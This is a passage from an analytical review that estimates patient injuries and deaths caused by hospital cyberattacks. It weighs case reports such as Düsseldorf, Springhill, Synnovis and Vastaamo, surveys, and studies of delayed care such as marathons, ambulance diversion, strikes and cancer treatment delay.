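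### Ordinary downtime

Hospital computers also fail for mundane reasons, usually at one hospital at a time. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* describes interviews with staff after a hospital's pathology computer system broke down. Most believed that no patient had been harmed, but they disagreed about how close the hospital had come to a serious incident. Patients waited a long time for test results. Junior doctors struggled without routine blood tests, while senior doctors seemed largely untroubled.

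Staff can reliably report delays and workarounds, but they could easily miss a small rise in deaths. If mortality among 500 inpatients rose by one percentage point, five more people would die, and each death might look like the natural course of an illness. Staff's belief that nobody was harmed is therefore weak evidence about mortality. The drug-chart errors that Mehta and colleagues counted during a London outage could overstate harm, because many of them may have injured nobody.

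Tully and colleagues' summary of the wider literature also associates unplanned downtime with more errors and slower work, but finds little general evidence on what happens to patients. Ordinary failures also tend to leave some systems working. Doctors who lose the laboratory system may still have the patient's history, the scans and a working telephone, whereas a cyberattack can remove all of these at once. Studies of ordinary downtime are most useful for showing which tasks go wrong, and probably understate how much an attack adds to the risk.

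### Duration, breadth and spare capacity

A longer outage exposes more patients, though not in proportion to its length. The average attacked hospital in the Medicare study had about 33 Medicare patients in its beds when the attack began, and it normally admitted about nine more a day. At that rate, a one-day outage would expose about 42 Medicare patients, a 16-day outage about 180, and an outage as long as Ireland's about 1,200.

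The added risk per patient may also change during an outage. It could fall as staff get better at working on paper and technicians restore the most important systems. But Moore and colleagues heard that the Irish backup systems held only the last 7 to 15 days of basic patient data, which soon went out of date. Some staff were also working 16-hour days. No study described here measures which of these effects is stronger, so an estimate for a long outage that applies the risk from the first days to later patients should also test higher and lower values.

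Breadth matters because each additional hospital that fails both displaces patients and removes a place that could have treated them. If hospitals with a share *s* of a region's patients fail, and a fraction *f* of their patients go to the hospitals that still work, then:

**extra patients at working hospitals = f × s ÷ (1 − s)**

Suppose a fifth of the failed hospitals' patients go elsewhere (*f* = 0.2). If those hospitals normally treat a fifth of the region's patients, the other hospitals see 5% more patients. If they treat half, the increase is 20%, and if they treat four-fifths, it is 80%. The formula assumes that displaced patients spread out evenly, so the nearest hospital would often see a larger increase.

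The share of patients displaced helps to explain why WannaCry and the San Diego attack affected neighbouring hospitals so differently. WannaCry infected about 18% of the English trusts with emergency departments, and those trusts lost 6% of their visits. Even if all of those patients had gone to other trusts, visits there would have risen by only about 1%. In San Diego, Scripps handled about a quarter of inpatient stays and diverted its emergency ambulances for weeks. If every ambulance had gone elsewhere, arrivals at the other hospitals would have risen by about a third. At the two hospitals that Dameff and colleagues studied, they rose by 35%.

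The danger depends on the share of local hospitals that are down, *s*, rather than the national share. An outage at a third of a country's hospitals may be manageable if they are scattered, but very dangerous if they include every hospital in one area. As *s* approaches 100%, hospitals can no longer divert patients nearby, so patients must stay at a hospital without computers, travel out of the region or go without care. Ireland avoided the extreme case partly because private hospitals could take some urgent cancer patients.

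Spare capacity also includes expertise. Irish trauma specialists normally review scans remotely for smaller hospitals, but Straw and colleagues report that the outage severely limited this. A small hospital could have had an empty bed and a surgeon on duty but no specialist able to see the patient's scan.

Scaling up the effects of a limited outage can give the wrong estimate for a wider one. Ghafur and colleagues estimated that emergency visits would have fallen by about 21,000 if WannaCry had infected every NHS trust, but they assumed that every trust would lose patients at the same rate as the infected ones. Those patients would have had no uninfected trust to go to. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how the wider system would have coped.

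For the same reason, ten attacks that disable all ten hospitals in a region at once would probably kill more people than ten similar attacks spread over several years, but the evidence from these outages is too weak to say how many more. An estimate for attacks that hit many hospitals at once should start with the added risk measured at individual attacked hospitals, then test a higher risk for emergency patients who have no working hospital within reach.

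## Injuries and deaths traced to individual patients

Statistical studies estimate how many extra patients die during cyberattacks, but they cannot identify those patients. Prosecutors, courts and hospital investigators instead examine individual deaths and ask whether the attack was to blame. They apply different tests, so one might link a death to an attack when another would not.

### The diverted patient in Düsseldorf

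In September 2020, ransomware disabled the servers of Düsseldorf's university hospital, and the hospital turned ambulances away. One ambulance took a severely ill woman to Wuppertal instead, and she died shortly afterwards. The detour delayed her treatment by an hour, according to The Local. Investigators suspected that the attackers had meant to hit the affiliated university. The attackers handed over a decryption key when police told them that patients' lives were at risk.

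DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported that prosecutors had opened a negligent homicide investigation and that the state justice ministry had suggested the delay killed the patient. The New York Times called it the first known death from a cyberattack. Fortune (2020) corrected the story two months later, after the journalist William Ralston followed up on the investigation for Wired.

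Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, concluded that the ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital did not cause a woman's death. According to Ralston's account, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death*, investigators obtained an autopsy, consulted doctors and reconstructed the events minute by minute. Hartmann decided that the woman was already so ill when the ambulance collected her that she would have died at any hospital.

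Negligent homicide is hard to prove in a criminal court, but the prosecutors would not have had to show that she would otherwise have recovered. One person Ralston interviewed said it would be enough to prove that the hack made a patient die a few hours earlier. Hartmann thought the hour's delay had made no difference at all, which is a stronger conclusion than that the case could not be proved.

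Hartmann's conclusion is a judgement about what would have happened and could be wrong, but it is much better evidence than the ministry's suggestion, made within days of the death. A count of deaths caused by cyberattacks should leave this one out. Many lists still include it, and even the 2026 review by Straw and colleagues cites the original news reports in its introduction without mentioning Hartmann's conclusion.

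Hartmann did expect ransomware to cause a death eventually. He said an attack could be decisive for a patient with a slightly less severe condition.

### A newborn at Springhill Medical Center

Teiranni Kidd gave birth to her daughter, Nicko Silar, at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, on 17 July 2019, during a ransomware attack. The baby had severe brain injuries and died nine months later, after intensive care at another hospital. Kidd sued the hospital while her daughter was still alive. She claimed that it had not told her about the attack and that failed electronic devices had kept the doctor from monitoring the baby properly, according to an Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2021).

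The umbilical cord had wrapped around the baby's neck. According to HIPAA Journal, the lawsuit alleged that staff were distracted by the attack and failed to run tests that would have revealed this, and that a wireless system for locating staff was down. Kidd also said she would have gone to another hospital if she had known about the outage.

Kidd's suit includes text messages between the obstetrician and the nurse manager. In them, the obstetrician called the death preventable and said she would certainly have performed a caesarean section if she had known about the baby's heart rate, according to Forsythe-Stephens.

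If the case had gone to trial, Kidd would have had to show that the hospital's failures probably caused the death, a lower standard than a criminal court requires. No court decided the question, because the two sides settled. This Week Health's *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* reports that they reached the settlement in April 2024 and that Kidd later asked the court to enforce it because the hospital had not paid. The hospital denied wrongdoing. The settlement is weak evidence about what caused the death, since a defendant may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

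The obstetrician's text messages are better evidence, because she knew the patient and a doctor has no obvious reason to exaggerate how avoidable a death was. But she wrote them with hindsight, and they became public through one side's lawsuit. No defence expert has questioned in open court whether a caesarean would have come in time. The outage probably helped to cause the death, though no official body has confirmed this.

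Kidd also blamed the hospital's decisions, not just the computer failure. Staff could have monitored the baby's heartbeat at the bedside even if the central displays had failed, and the hospital could have sent patients in labour elsewhere. If Kidd was right, the attack created the danger and the hospital's decisions then led to the injury.

None of the mortality studies in American hospitals would have recorded this death. It happened nine months after the attack, at a different hospital, and the national study by McGlave and colleagues covered only Medicare patients.

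### Synnovis and the meaning of a contributing cause

Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Two NHS hospital trusts own it jointly with SYNLAB, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). Ransomware struck it on 3 June 2024. Family doctors in six boroughs could not order blood tests, and hospitals could not match blood for transfusions in the usual way, so they gave everyone type O blood, which contributed to a national shortage. Synnovis also had to destroy about 20,000 samples that had degraded before anyone could test them.

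The health service then reviewed individual incidents to find out who had suffered harm. The results changed several times.

| Reported in | Incidents | Low harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 498 | 114 | 5 | 0 |
| January 2025 | Not given | Not given | 11 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Nearly 600 | 155 | 14 | 1 |

The first count came from the local NHS board while 91 events were still under review, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm* (2024). The second came from data that Bloomberg News obtained, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025). The third appears in Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025).

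Of the final 170 cases, 155 (91%) were low harm. In the NHS scheme, moderate harm means the patient needed further care but not immediate life-saving treatment. Severe harm includes permanent injury, a need for life-saving care or a possible loss of life expectancy (The Independent, *170 patients harmed as a result of cyber attack*). The 170 cases were therefore not all serious injuries, and an estimate of injuries should count the 15 moderate and severe cases separately.

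The fall in severe cases from two to one may mean that reviewers reclassified a case, or that the Bloomberg data covered different organisations. The published accounts do not give the reason.

In June 2025, a year after the attack, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation had identified "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result, according to The Independent's *Patient death at London hospital linked to cyber attack on NHS*. In a later ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025), the government told members of parliament that the attack had "contributed to the death of a patient". Of the four well-known cases, this is the only one in which the authorities have officially linked a death to the attack.

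The one severe case had also led to an investigation at King's. The patient in that case may be the one who died, so adding a death to the 170 could count the same person twice.

The trust did not name the other factors or say whether a prompt result would have saved the patient. NHS safety investigations look for ways to improve care and do not have to settle that question. A delay described as a contributing cause may therefore have made the difference between survival and death, or the patient may have died even with a prompt result.

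Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and will survive if either a blood test or an examination by a senior doctor reveals it in time. A cyberattack delays the test, and a staff shortage delays the examination. The patient would have lived if either the attack or the shortage had not happened. The death therefore belongs in full in both a count of deaths due to cyberattacks and a count of deaths due to short staffing, and adding the two counts together would count it twice.

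If the bleeding was already too severe to treat, the attack caused no additional death. The late test was still a failure of care, and an investigator might list it as a contributing factor.

Requiring an attack to be the sole cause would exclude almost every hospital death, because the patient's illness is nearly always a cause too. Counting every death in which an attack played some part would include too many, because some of those patients would have died anyway. An estimate of excess deaths needs the probability that the patient would have lived without the attack. If doctors who knew the King's case put that probability at 40%, the case would add 0.4 to the expected number of deaths. Nobody has published such a figure, so the case could add anything from almost zero to one.

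### Vastaamo and deaths after a theft of records

The attack on Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, harmed patients by exposing what they had told their therapists. A hacker stole Vastaamo's patient database in 2018 and tried to blackmail the company in 2020. He then published records online and demanded money from the patients. The database covered about 33,000 people, many of them children or people in treatment for severe trauma, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*.

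According to the district court's judgment of April 2024, Oikeus.fi's *Tuomio R23 3965*, patients received messages on 24 October 2020 demanding 200 euros in bitcoin within 24 hours, or 500 euros within 48 hours, to keep their records private. The messages reached 27,966 email addresses, and 20 people paid. The court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of offences including 9,231 counts of spreading private information and 20,745 counts of attempted aggravated extortion.

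The court found that Kivimäki had caused great suffering and had threatened his victims with a serious crime that would endanger their lives or health, but it did not convict him of causing anyone's death. An appeal court raised his sentence from six years and three months to six years and eleven months, MTV Uutiset reports, and the conviction became final in 2026 when the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal. Kivimäki denies carrying out the attack.

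The evidence on suicide comes from outside the verdict, and there is no official count. Jenni Raiskio, a lawyer for about 1,500 of the victims, said that relatives had contacted her firm about family members who had killed themselves. Some died when they learned of the leak and others during the criminal proceedings, according to MTV Uutiset. Newsday reports that Raiskio spoke of at least a few deaths. Straw and colleagues mention one patient's suicide.

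Some suicides would have occurred in a group this large even without a breach. Finland's suicide rate is roughly 13 a year per 100,000 people, so 33,000 people at average risk would have about four suicides a year, or about 15 between the blackmail messages and Raiskio's statement in March 2024. Psychotherapy patients probably have a higher risk than average. A few suicides among Vastaamo's patients therefore do not show that there were more than expected.

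The relatives described when these people died and what was troubling them, which the number alone does not show. The breach probably contributed to at least one suicide. How many people would otherwise be alive is unknown, partly because suicide usually has several causes and partly because Raiskio's firm heard from only some of the families. Finnish researchers could study this properly by using national health and death registers to compare suicides among Vastaamo's patients with those among similar patients of other clinics.

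Any estimate needs a separate term for these deaths, because the added risk came from stolen records and would have been the same if every computer at Vastaamo had kept working.

### Why known cases are too few

Investigators can identify a death from a cyberattack only if the evidence singles it out. For most patients it does not. In the example used earlier, an attack raises the number of deaths among 1,000 inpatients from 30 to 40. If nothing else distinguishes the 40 patients, the probability that the attack caused any particular death is:

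**probability of causation = (R − 1) ÷ R**

Here *R* is the risk of death during the attack divided by the ordinary risk. In the example *R* is 1.33, so the probability that the attack caused a given death is 25%. A court that asked whether the attack had probably caused each death would answer no in all 40 cases, even though the attack caused ten of the deaths. To answer yes on statistics alone, the court would need an *R* above 2.

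The Medicare study suggests that the real increase in deaths is closer to 20%, which gives a probability of about 17% that the attack caused a particular patient's death. Medical evidence can raise that probability, as the obstetrician's messages did at Springhill. But there is usually no such evidence when a frail patient with pneumonia dies after a four-hour delay in antibiotics, and the death certificate records pneumonia as the cause.

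Some deaths also happen too late or too far away for anyone to connect them to an attack. Straw and colleagues quote a relative who wrote on Reddit that an attack had cancelled a patient's follow-up scan. The patient's small-cell lung cancer came back unnoticed, and the patient died. A hospital would have to review cancelled appointments months later to find such a case. Harm to patients diverted to other hospitals is just as easy to miss, since the hospital that turned them away may never learn what happened to them.

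Hospitals have little reason to search for these deaths, because finding that an outage killed a patient gives the family evidence for a lawsuit. Incident reporting also tends to break down during an attack. Choudhuri and colleagues, cited by Straw and colleagues, report that there was no systematic data on near misses or patient outcomes for the downtime caused by attacks on Indian intensive care units.

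The London review was unusually thorough. It covered three hospital organisations, two mental health trusts and primary care in six boroughs (Patient Safety Learning, 2025). Even so, the NHS at first reported no significant harm, as Patient Safety Learning noted at the time, and the death became public only a year after the attack. Without such a review, a similar death from another attack might never become public.

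A death can also be wrongly attributed to an attack, as in Düsseldorf, and one such error matters in a list of four cases. But missing a real case is much more likely than reporting a false one, so the public count of deaths is almost certainly too low. The statistical estimate of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients alone is far larger than the number of public cases anywhere. An estimate of total deaths should therefore not start from the public cases.

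### A catalogue of 316 harms

Straw and colleagues collected a much larger set of reports for their review, published in September 2026. They searched five medical databases for studies from January 2004 to July 2026 and found 16,829 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they read 878 reports in full and kept 59 studies, which described attacks in 13 countries. In these studies they identified 132 harms to patients.

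The researchers then searched 3,408 health-related forums on Reddit for names of attacks and other terms from the studies. The search returned 779 posts. Clinicians on the team judged that 184 described harm to patients, which brought the total to 316.

Clinicians assigned each harm to the medical specialty it affected. When a harm, such as the loss of software used in operating theatres, affected several specialties, they assigned it to each. The team developed the categories from what it found rather than fixing them in advance.

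The team defined "harm" broadly to include disruptions that clinicians considered a risk to patients. The catalogue could therefore include an orthopaedic surgeon's loss of the software for choosing implant sizes, even if every operation went well. It also contains reports of deaths, the San Diego cardiac arrest results for a whole group of patients, and posts about one person's missed prescription.

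Harms in the studies most often affected patients in emergency and acute medicine, general surgery and cancer care. Psychiatry, neurology, general medicine and obstetrics appeared more often in the Reddit posts. The 30 neurology posts came mostly from people with migraine or chronic pain who could not get their usual treatment.

Researchers tend to study hospital records, which contain little about patients at home without medicine. The Reddit posts are useful for finding such harms, but they are poor evidence that any particular event happened because the team could not check them against medical records. One post alleged that a monitor had followed the mother's heart rate instead of the baby's and that the baby had no brain activity after birth. Other staff discussed the widely reported "baby ransomware death" and described similar cases of their own. It is unclear how many separate babies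 these posts concern.

Across both sources, Straw and colleagues identify two groups of patients at particular risk: people with time-critical emergencies, and people who depend on digital systems for ongoing treatment and can deteriorate quickly without it, such as patients with diabetes or cancer.

This evidence does not give a rate of harm, because the review has no count of the patients exposed to attacks. Its 316 entries depend on which attacks researchers chose to write about and who posts on Reddit. Several papers describe the same Irish attack, so heavily studied events contribute more entries. Similarly, if cancer specialists had written twice as many papers, cancer would have appeared more often in the catalogue even if patients had suffered the same harm. Straw and colleagues say that their data cannot show how likely or how large the harm is in any specialty.

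The review is less cautious about the quality of the studies, which it describes as having a low risk of bias. It based that rating on the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool, a checklist with different questions for different kinds of research. The review classified 14 studies as "quantitative descriptive" and answered yes to every question about all of them. Those questions include whether the sample represents the target population and whether the statistical analysis is appropriate.

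Several of those 14 studies compare patients during an attack with other patients and attribute the difference to the attack. The main danger is confounding, where something other than the attack explains the difference. The tool has a separate set of questions for non-randomised comparisons, including one about confounding, but the review did not use that set. The San Diego study of 78 cardiac arrests therefore received the same perfect marks as the national Medicare study, even though it was far smaller and had incomplete data on factors that strongly affect survival.

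The rating is also too generous for some of the qualitative studies. The reviewers judged that nine of the 59 lacked clear research questions, and answered "can't tell" on whether the data in those nine could answer them. That answer is a reason to withhold judgement about bias. Two of the three people who selected the studies, Dameff and Tully, had co-written at least one of them, so an outside reviewer would have been a better judge of that work.

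The underlying examples were hard to check at first because an appendix that should have contained extracts from the catalogue duplicated another file. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) replaced the appendix in November 2026 in *Correction*. The correction did not change the number of harms.

### Interrupted cancer treatment

Some of the most detailed clinical reports come from cancer care. Ades and colleagues, whose study is among the 59, described a cancer centre in Vermont that lost its records and scheduling systems in an attack. Infusion visits, in which patients receive chemotherapy or other drugs through a vein, initially fell by 63%, and total outpatient visits fell by 41%.

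The number of patients who came for infusions fell to 37% of normal. The centre ranked patients by need to decide who would receive them, giving priority to those whose organs were in imminent danger or whose pain was getting worse. It also delayed some stem cell transplants and paused clinical trials.

The 63% measures how much treatment the centre lost at first, and is a much weaker guide to how many patients became sicker. Staff could make up some of the missed visits later, and if the ranking worked, the patients who waited were those least likely to be harmed by a delay. Multiplying the missed visits by the average benefit of chemotherapy would therefore overstate the harm. But some patients who seemed able to wait may have done worse because of the delay. To find out, researchers would have to follow the centre's patients for years and compare them with similar patients elsewhere.

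Interruptions are more dangerous in radiotherapy. Doctors divide the total dose into many small ones so that healthy tissue can recover between them, but after a long gap the planned total may no longer be enough to destroy the tumour. O'Shea and colleagues reported on five Irish patients whose radiotherapy stopped during the 2021 attack on the Health Service Executive. According to Straw and colleagues, the interruption put these patients at risk of rapid tumour regrowth and lowered their tumour control probability, the chance that treatment destroys every cancer cell that could restart the tumour.

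A simple model shows why a gap matters:

**tumour control probability = e^(−N)**

Here *N* is the average number of such cells that survive the full course. If *N* is 0.1, the probability of control is about 90%. If a gap lets the surviving cells double, *N* becomes 0.2 and the probability falls to about 82%, so the tumour would return in roughly eight more patients in 100. These numbers are only an illustration. Tumours grow at very different speeds, and doctors can often compensate for a gap by giving larger or more frequent doses.

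The five cases are good evidence that the attack interrupted treatment in a way that could reduce the chance of a cure. They don't show how often this happened, because there are too few of them and O'Shea and colleagues did not choose them as a sample of all Irish radiotherapy patients. A patient whose cancer returns two years later cannot know whether it would have returned without the interruption. An estimator can use case reports like these to decide which patients to include, but must take the size of the added risk from larger studies of delayed treatment.

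### Asking IT staff about deaths

News articles about hospital cyberattacks often say that about a quarter of healthcare organisations saw more deaths after an attack. The figure comes from surveys by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm. In its 2021 survey of 597 IT and computer security staff at healthcare organisations, 22% of those whose organisation had suffered a ransomware attack said that mortality had increased. In its 2024 survey of 648 such staff, 28% of those who said an attack had disrupted patient care reported increased mortality.

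Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals, sponsored the first survey, and the security company Proofpoint sponsored the second. Both companies benefit if hospitals believe that attacks kill patients, so they had a reason to ask about deaths and to publicise a high figure, although sponsorship does not make the answers false.

The larger problem is that the respondents could hardly have known the answer. The Medicare study implies fewer than one extra death for every two attacked hospitals, which is too few for anyone to notice at a single hospital, even with access to its death records. IT staff usually can't see those records.

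Some respondents may have heard from colleagues about a particular death, while others may have reasoned that so much disruption must have killed someone, and the surveys cannot distinguish between them. People who had been through a frightening attack may also have been more willing to take part, which would raise the percentage.

The answers also don't show how many patients died. A hospital with one extra death and a hospital with 20 would both count as reporting higher mortality. Multiplying the number of attacked hospitals by 25% would at best give the number of hospitals where an IT worker believed that deaths had risen. IT staff are much better placed to report which systems failed and for how long, and surveying them about this could improve estimates of how many patients each attack exposes.

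## What studies of delayed care add

Evidence on deaths from cyberattacks comes from few events. McGlave and colleagues studied 74 attacks, and the San Diego research on cardiac arrests covered 78 patients. Road closures, crowded emergency departments and strikes have delayed or weakened care for many more people, and some studies of these events relate the length of a delay to the number of deaths. Analysts can use these results to estimate harm to patients whom the cyberattack studies barely cover, such as heart attack patients in diverted ambulances and cancer patients whose treatment is postponed.

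### Heart patients who arrive late

A big-city marathon closes roads for a morning, which slows ambulances carrying patients unconnected to the race. *Delays in emergency care and mortality during major US marathons* (Jena, Mann and colleagues, 2017) studied Medicare patients aged 65 and over who were admitted to hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest in 11 American cities. It compared patients admitted on marathon days with those admitted on the same day of the week in the five weeks before and after, and with patients from nearby areas that the race did not affect.

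On marathon days, 323 of 1,145 patients (28.2%) died within 30 days, compared with 2,757 of 11,074 (24.9%) on other days, a difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.0). Ambulance journeys before noon took 4.4 minutes longer than usual, but evening journeys, after the roads had reopened, took no longer. The result held for patients with at least five chronic conditions, who were unlikely to be running the marathon. Patients also received similar treatment in hospital on marathon days and other days, so the delay is the most likely cause of the extra deaths.

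A 3.3-point rise in mortality is large for a 4.4-minute delay. The true delay was probably longer, because a quarter of the patients drove themselves and, as Jena says in Wood's *Running a Risk*, may have lost more time than the ambulances did. Chance may also have inflated the mortality estimate.

Shen and Hsia's study of 1.35 million Medicare heart attack patients suggests that permanent emergency department closures have a smaller effect per minute of delay. Where a closure added more than 30 minutes to the drive to the nearest emergency department, 90-day mortality rose by 6.58%, according to the review *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes*. Even if that figure means percentage points rather than a relative increase, the rise is at most 0.22 points per added minute, compared with 0.75 in the marathon study. Shen and Hsia concluded that lost time explained most of the rise,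 more than lost access to specialised heart treatment.

Studies of ambulance diversion are closer to what happens in a cyberattack. *Association between ambulance diversion and survival among patients with acute myocardial infarction* (2011) compared 11,625 Medicare heart attack patients in four California counties by how long their nearest emergency department was on diversion that day. Diversion of less than 12 hours made no significant difference to deaths. The table compares patients whose nearest department was on diversion for 12 hours or more with those whose nearest department was open all day.

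| Died within | No diversion | 12 hours or more | Adjusted difference (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15% | 19% | 3.24 | 0.60 to 5.88 |
| 90 days | 22% | 26% | 2.89 | 0.13 to 5.64 |
| 9 months | 28% | 33% | 2.93 | 0.15 to 5.71 |
| 1 year | 29% | 35% | 3.04 | 0.33 to 5.75 |

The mortality gap was about as wide after a year as after a month. If diversion had only hastened deaths by a few weeks, the gap would have closed. The working paper on attacked hospitals found no clear rise in 30-day mortality, which left open whether the patients who died would have died soon anyway. For heart attacks, at least, the extra deaths seem to have shortened lives by a year or more.

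For the group with higher mortality, the researchers knew only that the nearest emergency department was on diversion. Some of these patients may have been treated there anyway, although UCSF's announcement of the study, *Heart Attack Death Rates Linked to Ambulance Diversion* (2011), calls them "diverted patients". The 3.24-point difference combines the effects of longer journeys and of crowded hospitals, so it does not measure the added risk of being in a diverted ambulance.

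*Ambulance diversion and myocardial infarction mortality* covers all 9,743 heart attack deaths in New York City in 1999 and 2000, including people who never reached a ward. When at least a quarter of a borough's emergency departments were on diversion at once, heart attack deaths there rose by 17%. On the seven worst days, when departments spent more than 20% of their time on diversion, deaths rose by 47%. Low levels of diversion had no detectable effect, which fits the idea that a region can absorb the loss of one hospital more easily than several. But the study measured the number of deaths, not the share of heart attack patients who died, so some of the rise could reflect more heart attacks on busy days.

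Diversion can also send patients to a less suitable hospital. *Ambulance Diversion Associated With Reduced Access To Cardiac Technology* found that, in 26 California counties, patients whose nearest emergency department had been on diversion for a long time were 4.6% less likely to have a blocked artery reopened or bypassed, and their one-year mortality was 9.8% higher in relative terms.

The average again hides differences between groups. *Impact Of Ambulance Diversion* (Hsia, Sarkar and Shen, 2017) covers 91,263 Californian heart attack patients of all ages. On days with at least 12 hours of diversion, one-year mortality increased by 3.09 percentage points more for Black patients than for white patients, but there was no significant difference at 30 days. A cyberattack study that counted deaths for only a month could miss a gap like this.

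### Strikes, and care that was reduced without harm

*Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2010) examines 50 nurses' strikes at 43 hospitals in New York State, using difference-in-differences with other hospitals in the same region for comparison. The rate of in-hospital death within ten days of admission rose by 0.36 percentage points from a baseline of 1.86%, a relative increase of 19.4%. Among the 38,228 patients admitted during strikes, that is about 138 extra deaths. Readmissions within 30 days rose by 6.5%. The final version, published in 2012, reports slightly smaller increases of 18.3% for deaths and 5.7% for readmissions.

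Patients had about as many procedures as usual and stayed about as long, so the problem was probably worse care rather than less care. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses admitted as many patients as usual, but their mortality still rose by 0.31 points, almost as much as the 0.35 points at the other hospitals. Replacement nurses do not know the hospital's routines. During a computer outage, the usual staff cannot follow the routines they know, which may be dangerous for similar reasons.

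The strike study also offers some evidence on younger patients, whom the Medicare research on cyberattacks left out. Its patients were 44.5 years old on average, and their deaths rose by close to the roughly 20% that the Medicare results imply for patients in hospital when an attack began. The absolute increase was less than a third of the Medicare figure of 1.27 percentage points, because fewer of these younger patients would ordinarily die. If outages and strikes weaken care to a similar degree, applying the Medicare figure to patients of all ages would greatly overstate deaths.

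Several studies found no harm when hospitals provided less care or changed who provided it. Gruber and Kleiner describe a strike by junior doctors in a Spanish emergency department, where senior doctors filled in. Patients had fewer tests and shorter stays, and deaths and readmissions did not change significantly. A month-long anaesthetists' strike in San Francisco had no significant effect on appendix operation outcomes. During a slowdown by doctors in Los Angeles, deaths from elective surgery fell, although deaths linked to emergency room transfers rose.

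McGlave and colleagues cite research in Senegal that found no drop in the quality of primary care at busy times, and the study of heart patients admitted while senior cardiologists were away at conferences. A longer journey can even be worthwhile if it ends at a better hospital. *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* reports that 60-day mortality fell when a British health service merged three emergency departments into one specialised hospital.

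These results are weak evidence that outages are safe. The Spanish patients saw more experienced doctors than usual, and the British hospital was built for emergencies. Doctors in these cases never lost their patients' records, scans and blood results all at once.

### Weeks of delay in cancer treatment

*Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for cancer. It combined 34 studies of 1.27 million patients with seven types of cancer and estimated a hazard ratio for each four weeks of delay. A ratio of 1.08 means patients have an 8% higher risk of death than similar patients treated four weeks sooner.

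The ratio was 1.06 to 1.08 for surgery and 1.09 for radiotherapy as the main treatment for head and neck cancer. For chemotherapy and other drug treatment it ranged from 1.01 to 1.28. Delay had a statistically significant effect for 13 of the 17 treatments. For radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery, the ratio was 0.98, so there was no sign of harm. Hanna and colleagues convert the ratio to other lengths of delay as follows:

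**relative risk = (four-week hazard ratio)^(weeks of delay ÷ 4)**

For breast cancer surgery, a 12-week delay gives a 26% higher risk of death (1.08³). A two-week delay, about as long as the average disruption in the THREAT database, gives a risk about 4% higher (1.08^0.5). If 12% of patients would ordinarily die, delaying surgery by two weeks for 1,000 patients would cause four or five extra deaths, most of them long after the hospital had restored its computers.

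All 34 studies were observational. Some patients wait longer because they are too ill to start treatment, which would make delay look more dangerous than it is. But patients who survive a long wait may have slower-growing tumours, which would make delay look safer than it is. Hanna and colleagues warn against applying the formula to total waits outside the range they studied, about 4 to 16 weeks. The formula covers delays in starting a treatment, not interruptions to radiotherapy that has already begun.

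### CISA's model of hospital strain

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to connect cyberattacks to deaths through crowding in intensive care. CISA's *Provide Medical Care is in Critical Condition* (2021) used data from March 2020 to January 2021 to relate the share of intensive care beds in use to excess deaths two, four and six weeks later. It predicted 15,000 excess deaths nationally two weeks after intensive care use reached 75%. A separate analysis in the report found that hospitals in a network attacked in October 2020 were more likely than hospitals outside it to have high intensive care use over the following months.

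CISA then combined the two findings, reasoning that the attack increased strain and that strain increases deaths. But it did not measure deaths at the attacked hospitals, and said that none had been directly attributed to the attack. It also did not publish how much the attack increased intensive care use, so nobody can multiply the two results to estimate the number of deaths.

The evidence for each link is also weak. Covid-19 fills intensive care beds and kills people over the following weeks, so bed occupancy and deaths would rise together even if crowding harmed nobody. The comparison of hospitals took account of the date and each hospital's size and type, but CISA does not mention local infection rates. A local wave of Covid-19 could have filled the network's beds even without the attack. The comparison also covers only one attack.

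*Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the first analysis, used data up to July 2021 and left out the cyberattack. It predicted 12,000 excess deaths at 75% intensive care use and 80,000 once use exceeded 100%. French and colleagues say that intensive care use is a marker of wider problems, not a direct cause of the deaths. They also infer from their curve that harm grows exponentially as strain increases, but the type of regression they used normally assumes an exponential curve, so the shape is not independent evidence.

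A study of 620 American hospitals during the Delta wave of Covid-19 provides better evidence on crowding. It compared patients' deaths with how heavily loaded each hospital was, and attributed about one in five Covid-19 deaths to the strain, according to CIDRAP's *Hospital caseload strain may have contributed to 1 in 5 COVID deaths*. This supports testing a higher added risk for attacks that happen when hospitals are already full. An estimate of deaths from cyberattacks should not include the CISA figures.

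### From a delay to expected deaths

If attacks delayed care for 1,000 older patients with heart attacks or cardiac arrests by about as much as a marathon does, 282 of them would die within 30 days instead of 249. That is 33 extra deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 60.

For a single cyberattack, the number is much smaller. A hospital that treats 300 heart attacks a year would see about 13 in 16 days. If it diverted all of them and each faced the same added risk, the expected number of extra deaths would be 13 × 0.033, or about 0.4.

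Converting a delay of a different length into deaths is much less certain. If the average delay were ten minutes, the marathon study's 0.75 percentage points per minute would give 75 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, while the study of permanent closures would give at most 22. Both calculations assume that every minute of delay does the same harm, which is unlikely. An estimate should use the 3.3 percentage points for delays of a few minutes and give a range for longer ones.

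### Where the comparison fails

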